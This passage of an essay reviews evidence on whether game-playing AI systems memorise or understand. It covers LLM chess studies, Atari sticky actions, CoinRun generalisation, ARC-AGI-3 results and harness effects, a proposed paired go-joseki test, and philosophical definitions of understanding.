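*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared models available in February 2026. Each pair played 40 games. The models received the board and the moves played so far, but not a list of legal moves. A model lost the game if it failed four times in a row to give a valid move. Gemini 3 Pro came first with a rating of 1325, ahead of o3 with 1009 and GPT-5.2 with 933. The Claude 4.5 models were all below 240. The scale sets the weakest model to zero, so these ratings can't be compared with human ratings. All the models ran with their developers' default settings, which may have given some much more time to reason than others.

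The organisers noticed that the models always chose the Sicilian Defence, one of the most popular replies to White's usual first move. To check whether the rankings depended on this, they ran a second competition in which each game started from one of 20 common openings, with each side's first move already played. The rankings were similar, which shows that the leaders weren't winning because of one favourite opening. But this is a weak test of generalisation, since the models' training data probably covered all 20 openings.

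According to Stockfish, the models were roughly level early in the games, and the differences between them grew in the middle. The weaker models also made more invalid moves as the games went on. This pattern would appear if all the models knew the openings but differed in how well they played afterwards. It would also appear if each model played at the same standard throughout, because small advantages take time to accumulate and there are fewer chances to lose a piece in the opening.

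*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026), a Princeton study, has the newest of these results. Two leading models, allowed to reason at length, each played 32 games against eight engines of known strength. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an estimated 2201 on the Lichess scale and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. The median Lichess rating is 2730 for grandmasters and 2470 for FIDE masters, who are two titles lower. With only 32 games per model, the estimates could easily be off by 100 points, and newer models may well play better.

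This is a large improvement on 2025, when o3 was 272 points below Maia-1100 in *ChessArena*, which would put it somewhere near 1330 on Lichess. The gain appears to be several hundred points in little more than a year, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different opponents and settings.

Remembered openings can't account for play at this level. Every game in the Princeton study started from one of two very common openings, but the models then had to play on for dozens of moves. The study also tested them on 1,000 positions from human games, counting a move as a mistake if it reduced the expected score by at least 10 percentage points compared with Stockfish's choice. Gemini avoided mistakes in 89% of positions and GPT-5.6 Sol in 87%. Most positions from the middle of a game are new, so the models must be able to choose reasonable moves that they haven't seen anyone play.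 But these were still ordinary positions full of familiar patterns, so the results don't show how the same models would do on random boards.

### Queen and the engine inside it

The Princeton study mainly presented Queen, a language model that plays chess and explains its moves. Queen's estimated rating is 2697, about 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Queen is a much smaller model. Its strength comes from an Lc0 network that the researchers built into it. They could remove or replace parts of the system to investigate where its skill came from. This is much harder with a general language model, because its chess knowledge is spread through the same network as the rest of its knowledge.

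Queen has two main parts: the Lc0 chess network and SmolLM3, a small general language model with little or no special training in chess. The Lc0 network can play at close to superhuman strength without search, but it outputs only moves and winning chances. Extra layers between the two let SmolLM3 use the Lc0 network's internal activity as it generates text.

At first these layers carry no useful information, so the researchers trained them in stages while keeping both networks fixed. Queen first learned to answer questions about where the pieces stood, then about the moves they could make, and finally about the board after up to eight moves. By the end it answered at least 96% of new questions of each kind correctly. It then trained on about 8,400 explanations of positions written by GPT-5.6 Sol, after which its rating was 1782.

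The remaining improvement came from seven rounds of practice. In each round, Queen suggested three moves in a position and analysed the board after each of them. Another language model combined the three analyses into a single explanation of the original position. If Stockfish rated the explanation's main line above Queen's original one, Queen trained on the explanation. Queen thus learned to produce at once what it had previously found by looking a move further ahead. KataGo's network learns from its own search in much the same way.

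Bhaskar and colleagues then repeated the early training with one part missing. The table shows the results at the stage where the full system was rated 1782. The last column gives the share of 1,000 puzzles in which the first move was not a mistake.

| Version after the early training | Rating | First move in puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without the Lc0 network | 514 | 9.7% |
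| Without the questions about the board | 514 | 1.3% |

A rating of 514 seems to be the lowest the test could give, since another model received it after losing all 32 games. In the version without Lc0, the language model was given a written list of every piece and its square. It had the same information about the board and was trained on the same questions and explanations, but it could barely play. The skill at this stage therefore depended on what the Lc0 network had already computed about the position.

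The version in the last row still had the whole Lc0 network but did even worse, which is a reason not to attribute the skill to Lc0 alone. The language model couldn't use Lc0's knowledge until it had learned to read it. Removing each part shows that Queen needs both the network and the training that connects it to the language model.

The researchers also replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations with ones a program assembled from Stockfish's analysis and fixed phrases. Queen's rating at the same stage rose to 2115, so its early strength didn't depend on chess knowledge from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about 600 points weaker than the finished Queen.

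They didn't repeat these tests on the finished system. Seven rounds of practice added more than 900 points, and some of that skill may now be in the language model, which changed during this stage. Removing Lc0 from the finished Queen wouldn't settle this, because the language model has learned to depend on it. Putting the version without Lc0 through all seven rounds would be more informative, though that version might start too weak to produce many useful explanations.

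Queen could also be copying Lc0's preferred move and adding an explanation afterwards. To check, Bhaskar and colleagues chose 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, and Queen disagreed with Lc0 in 54% of them. They take this as a sign that Queen makes its own choices, but a slightly inaccurate copy would also often pick a different move when several are about equally good. Positions where Lc0's first choice is a mistake would be a better test, since a copy would usually repeat the mistake.

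Queen often recommends better moves than Gemini or GPT-5.6 Sol but gives worse reasons for them. As the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol rated how accurately each model used chess ideas such as forks and pins, on a scale from 1 to 5. Queen scored 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.61. The judge may have favoured its own style, but the researchers also found that Queen describes patterns that aren't on the board, and that the practice rounds can pass these errors on.

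## Tests that separate recall from understanding

A program that has memorised good moves can look skilful as long as it can rely on those moves. Researchers who train programs to play video games noticed this early. To test for it, they can disturb the program's actions or give it levels it never trained on, or even a completely new game. None of these tests quite matches the situation in the proverb, where a player knows a sequence well and has to notice that it doesn't fit the board. Testing for that requires pairs of boards like Duan's.

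### Replaying a stored game

The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play games made for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. In its original version, each game began in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick actions always had the same result. A program could therefore get a high score by finding one good sequence and repeating it without using any information from the screen.

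Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe a program called the Brute that takes advantage of the lack of randomness in its games. It stores the histories of its games in a branching tree, along with the points each branch earned. Trying an action once after a given history is enough to learn what it does, because the result will always be the same. The Brute follows the best branch it has found so far, and occasionally tries a random action in case that leads to a better one. It doesn't generalise between similar situations, and even two histories that lead to the same screen are separate entries in its tree.

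Machado and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the Brute, despite its crude method, beat the best learning program of its time in 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy was "sticky actions". At every step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the program's previous action instead of executing the new one. This has no effect while the program keeps choosing the same action, but it can delay any change of action. A stored sequence with c changes has a 0.75^c probability of running without a delay, which is about 6% for 10 changes and 0.3% for 20. After a delay, the game's history is probably one that the Brute has never stored, even if the screen looks almost the same as usual.

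Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and two learning programs for 50 million frames of each game, with and without sticky actions. The table shows average scores for the Brute and for DQN, which uses a neural network to choose actions from the screen.

| Game | Brute, nothing random | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, nothing random | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
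| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, its score fell by about 96% in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders. DQN's score never fell by more than 11%, and the other learning program's score never fell by more than 20%.

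The programs had trained with the sticky actions, though, so these figures compare methods of learning. They don't show how a program copes with disturbances it never trained on. Machado and colleagues reproduce results by Hausknecht and Stone that show this. A program that had trained on the undisturbed games got significantly worse under mild randomness. A version that had trained with random disturbances scored lower in the undisturbed games but held up better under randomness.

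Random starting positions are a weaker remedy. If the game makes the program wait between 0 and 30 steps before acting, there are only 31 possible starts, and the program could store a good sequence for each.

Sticky actions later became the default in a software package for this kind of research, described in *Dopamine* (2018). They usually lower scores there too, but the learning programs still improve with training.

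A program that copes with sticky actions must be responding to the screen rather than replaying a single sequence. But it may have memorised a whole level, including what to do near every obstacle, and could still fail on a level it hasn't seen.

### New levels of the same game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game built to test whether programs had memorised levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, and touching an obstacle ends the attempt. Code generates the levels, so the researchers could produce as many as they wanted and keep some back for testing.

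Some programs trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, while others got a new level every time. All trained for 256 million steps, so those with fewer levels repeated each one more often. The researchers used a small network and a deeper one, and repeated the experiment five times with different levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the programs solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
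|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 93% | 76% | 98% | 91% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| New level every time | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

Programs trained on only 100 levels had the best scores on their own levels and the worst on new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to score within three percentage points of the program that always trained on new levels. The small network still scored slightly lower than that program after training on 16,000 levels.

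The gap between performance on training levels and on new levels can mislead in the same way as the generalisation ratio for language models in chess. The small network trained on 16,000 levels and the deeper one trained on 4,000 both have a gap of less than two points, but the deeper network solved 96% of new levels and the small one 88%. The small network's gap closed partly because it got worse on its training levels, presumably because there were too many for it to memorise.

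The number of training levels that is enough varies from game to game. In another of the researchers' games, the program had to find its way through random mazes while seeing only the area around it. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones. It took 64,000 training mazes to shrink the gap to about one percentage point.

A program can also do well on new CoinRun levels without having learned that the goal is to reach the coin. The coin is always at the right-hand end, so a program that had learned to run right and avoid obstacles would do just as well as one that looked for the coin. Moving the coin would show which of these a program had learned. In a harder version, Cobbe and colleagues scattered several coins around each level, so running right was no longer enough. Programs trained on 100 of these levels averaged 14 points on them and only about 2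 on new ones. Programs that trained on a new level every time averaged about 16 both in training and on new levels.

New levels also come from the same generator as the training levels, so they contain the same kinds of obstacles. Cobbe and colleagues mention a study by Justesen and others in which success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator made the training levels. Removing one opening from an Othello network's training games has a similar weakness, because the remaining games contain many of the same positions.

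Findings differ on whether random disturbances during training prevent memorisation. Zhang and others found that programs often memorised particular mazes despite sticky actions and random starts. In CoinRun, however, Cobbe and colleagues found that replacing some of the program's actions with random ones during training improved its results on new levels, and helped more than several standard methods for preventing memorisation. The effect probably depends on how much randomness a game already has.

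### Games nobody has published

A tester can also keep the whole game secret. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents 135 small puzzle games that the foundation's designers invented to test AI systems. The foundation published 25 and keeps 110 private. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. An easy first level teaches the basic idea, and later levels combine several ideas.

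The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried not to imitate existing games. Under their test for similarity, two of their own games probably shared too much if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it. The human score of 100% therefore means that some people could solve each game, but a typical person might well fail several.

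The scoring rewards players who learn quickly. For a level that the AI completes, the score is

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number taken by a fairly typical person among those who completed the level. There is a cap for unusually fast solutions. An AI that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

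When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The scoring is harsh, so this doesn't mean the model could do nothing. The foundation stops a model after it has used five times as many actions as a human. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, using that many actions, would score about 0.27%.

Scores then rose quickly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for GPT-6 Astra on private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The last three rows of this table show the December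 scores from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes for GPT-5.6.

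Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. But the title goes too far. ARC Prize says the adapter lets the model remember its own earlier work and contains no rules or strategies for the games. The human players could also remember their recent thoughts. The standard harness is useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but the result with the adapter is better evidence of whether a model can learn a new game.

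### How a system could pass without learning the game

Scores on the published games are useless as evidence of understanding, as the ARC Prize Foundation itself showed by releasing a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human players' moves. Like the Brute nearly a decade earlier, the program repeats stored moves. Zeng and colleagues' 99% is also for the published games, although their system works very differently. A language model writes each game's rules as a program, checks them against what has happened so far and uses them to plan.

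Because the games are private, nobody can memorise the individual games, as ARC Prize says, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of home-made games in the same style. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used puzzles made of coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had evidently been trained on many of these puzzles, because when a prompt gave it only numbers, its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that the puzzles use.

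The foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the published ones to make such training less useful. This may not have removed the advantage entirely, and OpenAI doesn't publish what its models trained on.

There is good evidence that models also work out the rules during play. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on a much smaller, freely available model. The entry tests guesses about the rules with short series of actions and records in files which ones it has confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

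Recall of particular games can't explain these results, though practice on similar ones may account for part of the speed. But ARC-AGI-3 can't test for the joseki player's mistake, because its designers took care that no familiar habit would apply, and so a player never has to suppress one. A model could learn an unfamiliar game in a few dozen actions and still play a well-known joseki that doesn't suit the rest of the board.

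### A proposal for testing joseki in pairs

One proposed test, which has no results yet, would use 200 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair would have the same unfinished joseki in one corner, but they would differ by a single distant stone that reverses the right move, as the white stone at D4 does in Duan's example. The player would choose between two candidate moves on each board, and would pass a pair only by choosing correctly on both.

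A player that only recites joseki always plays the same move in the same corner, so it gets exactly one board of each pair right. It therefore gets 200 boards right but never both boards of a pair. A player that chooses by coin toss also gets about 200 boards right, but gets both boards right in about a quarter of the pairs.

| Player | Boards right (of 400) | Pairs with both right | Pairs with both wrong |
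|---|---|---|---|
| Pure reciter | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses between the two moves | about 200 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Reads 60% of pairs correctly, otherwise recites | 320 | 120 | 0 |
| Always right | 400 | 200 | 0 |

A reciter and a guesser can get the same share of boards right, but they differ in how many pairs they complete. A guesser would rarely complete more than about 62 pairs. A reciter never gets both boards in a pair wrong, so a player who does so in many pairs has noticed the distant stone but misjudges what it does.

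A program could still complete many pairs with a crude rule, such as switching moves whenever there is an extra stone far away. To catch this, the tester would add boards with a distant stone that changes nothing. In Duan's position, two such boards might look like this:

| Extra stone | Right move for White |
|---|---|
| None | Q18 |
| White at D4 | S17 |
| White at Q4, away from the ladder | Q18 |
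| Black at D4 | Q18 |

A program that responds to any extra white stone in the lower half of the board gets the third position wrong. One that checks only whether D4 is occupied gets the fourth wrong, since a black stone there can't rescue White's string. The tester should count a set only if the program gets all four positions right, because always playing Q18 would be right in 75% of them. Random guessing would get all four right in about 12 or 13 of 200 sets.

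A program could also fail the test because it is bad at reading ladders, as ELF OpenGo was. The tester therefore needs a second collection of 200 pairs in which the corner is an unfamiliar fight instead of a joseki. Each would match one of the joseki pairs in difficulty, with a ladder of the same length and a similar penalty for the wrong move. If the program completed 150 of the unfamiliar pairs but only 100 of the joseki pairs, familiarity would be making it play worse, as the proverb claims. If it completed 100 of each, familiarity would not explain its failures. With 200 pairs in each collection, a difference of about 20 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

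Programs that search should be tested with search on and off, to separate what the network does on its own from what the search corrects. A program that completed 20 joseki pairs without search and 190 with 10,000 visits would still handle joseki well in games, unless its opponents could force it to move very quickly. A language model can be tested in the same way by comparing its immediate answers with those it gives after reasoning at length.

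The hardest part would be finding the positions. The tester can't rely on KataGo for the right moves if KataGo is also being tested. A separate program that reads ladders exactly could check most of the boards, and a professional could check the rest. To get more pairs, it would be better to vary the stones elsewhere on the board than to use the eight rotations and reflections of one board, which would hardly be independent.

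The positions should also stay private. KataGo learned to beat particular circular groups after its developer added examples to its training, and could presumably learn 200 published joseki pairs in the same way. Even with secret positions, a high score would apply only to the kinds of dependence that the collection tests. A program could get most ladder pairs right by checking only for white stones along the ladder's diagonal, but it would fail when Black can make a ladder work again with a threat elsewhere, as in the game between Wang Yao and Lee Sedol. Some pairs should therefore depend on threats, neighbouring walls or komi.

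Human players could take the same test, with other problems separating the two boards of each pair so that the difference between them doesn't give the answer away. If amateurs who had learned joseki by rote did worse than equally strong players who hadn't, but only on the joseki pairs, this would be the first direct evidence for the proverb.

### What counts as understanding

If a program completed all 200 pairs and every control, some philosophers and AI researchers would say it understood these joseki. Others would first want to know how it had chosen its moves.

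François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, as *ARC-AGI-3* summarises it. By this definition, a program that needed millions of games to learn about ladders would get little credit for reading them perfectly, whereas a beginner who grasped the idea from two examples would get a lot. Chollet was defining intelligence rather than understanding, but his definition relies entirely on behaviour, so testers don't need to examine the player's internal workings.

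*ARC-AGI-3* also says that memorisation and retrieval had allowed AI to claim superhuman performance at go. That is hard to reconcile with how go programs play. They learn slowly, but this doesn't mean they are memorising, because their games leave all known positions early and KataGo's network plays well in new ones even without search.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that a system understands a property of a thing if it contains an adequate internal model that captures real regularities in it, has a stable connection to it and supports reliable predictions. Good behaviour alone isn't enough. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Freeborn counts a regularity as real if a short description of it takes less space than listing every case and predicts clearly better than chance. A procedure for reading ladders would qualify, since a few lines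 of code cover every ladder on every board, but a list of joseki with the right move for each board wouldn't, because it doesn't compress anything.

Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. Freeborn's main hypothesis is that neural networks do understand, but that their understanding is "fractured", made up of pieces that are each reliable in a limited area but have no small set of general principles connecting them. This fits KataGo's handling of circular groups quite well, because it learned to judge one family of rings after another without learning the general way of counting liberties that covers them all.

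Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also look for internal evidence, but divide understanding into three levels. A model has conceptual understanding when it represents different appearances of a thing as the same thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it keeps track of facts as they change. It has principled understanding when it replaces separate memorised facts with a compact mechanism that produces them. On this scale, Othello-GPT probably reaches the middle level, since it tracks the discs and uses its internal board to choose moves. It falls short of the highest level because it handles flipped discs with many local rules instead of one compact mechanism.

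Beckmann and Queloz stress that a single model can use crude shortcuts alongside much better mechanisms, so asking whether it understands go or chess as a whole is too broad. The mixture can also change during training. In grokking, a network seems for a long time only to memorise its examples, then suddenly starts to get new ones right, usually while becoming simpler internally. Running the paired test repeatedly during a go network's training could show whether something similar happens with ladders, which AlphaGo Zero learned surprisingly late.

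People who ask for an internal model often cite the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores a reply for every possible input. It would pass any test of behaviour while understanding nothing. Such a table for go would be far too large for any computer, so a real program that does well on enough secret positions must be doing something other than looking up answers. Having room to memorise also does not prove that a network has done so. Freeborn describes an experiment by Zhang and others in which networks learned completely random labels for their training examples, yet networks of the same kind generalised well when the labels were real.

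These definitions lead to very different conclusions about GNU Go's taisha pattern. Before the program plays a certain move in this joseki, it reads out a ladder on the whole board. It would therefore complete pairs based on the joseki, and anyone who judges by behaviour alone should say that it understands when the move works. Freeborn would probably agree to some extent, since the ladder reader is a compact and accurate model of how ladders behave. By Chollet's standard the program deserves no credit, because a programmer worked out that the joseki depends on a ladder and the program learned nothing.

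Behaviour seems to be enough to test for the fault the proverb describes. The proverb is about bad moves, and a player who changes their move when relevant stones change, but not when irrelevant ones do, isn't making those bad moves. Evidence from inside a network can also mislead when researchers don't connect it to behaviour. Probes found a representation of the board in the chess models that Balogh and Jelasity attacked, but errors in that representation didn't cause most of the illegal moves.

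Internal evidence is more useful for predicting failures that no one has thought to test. Before 2022, researchers would have had little reason to test KataGo on circular groups. If they had known that its network judged a group's safety by a local method that could count the same eye twice, circular groups would have been an obvious test.
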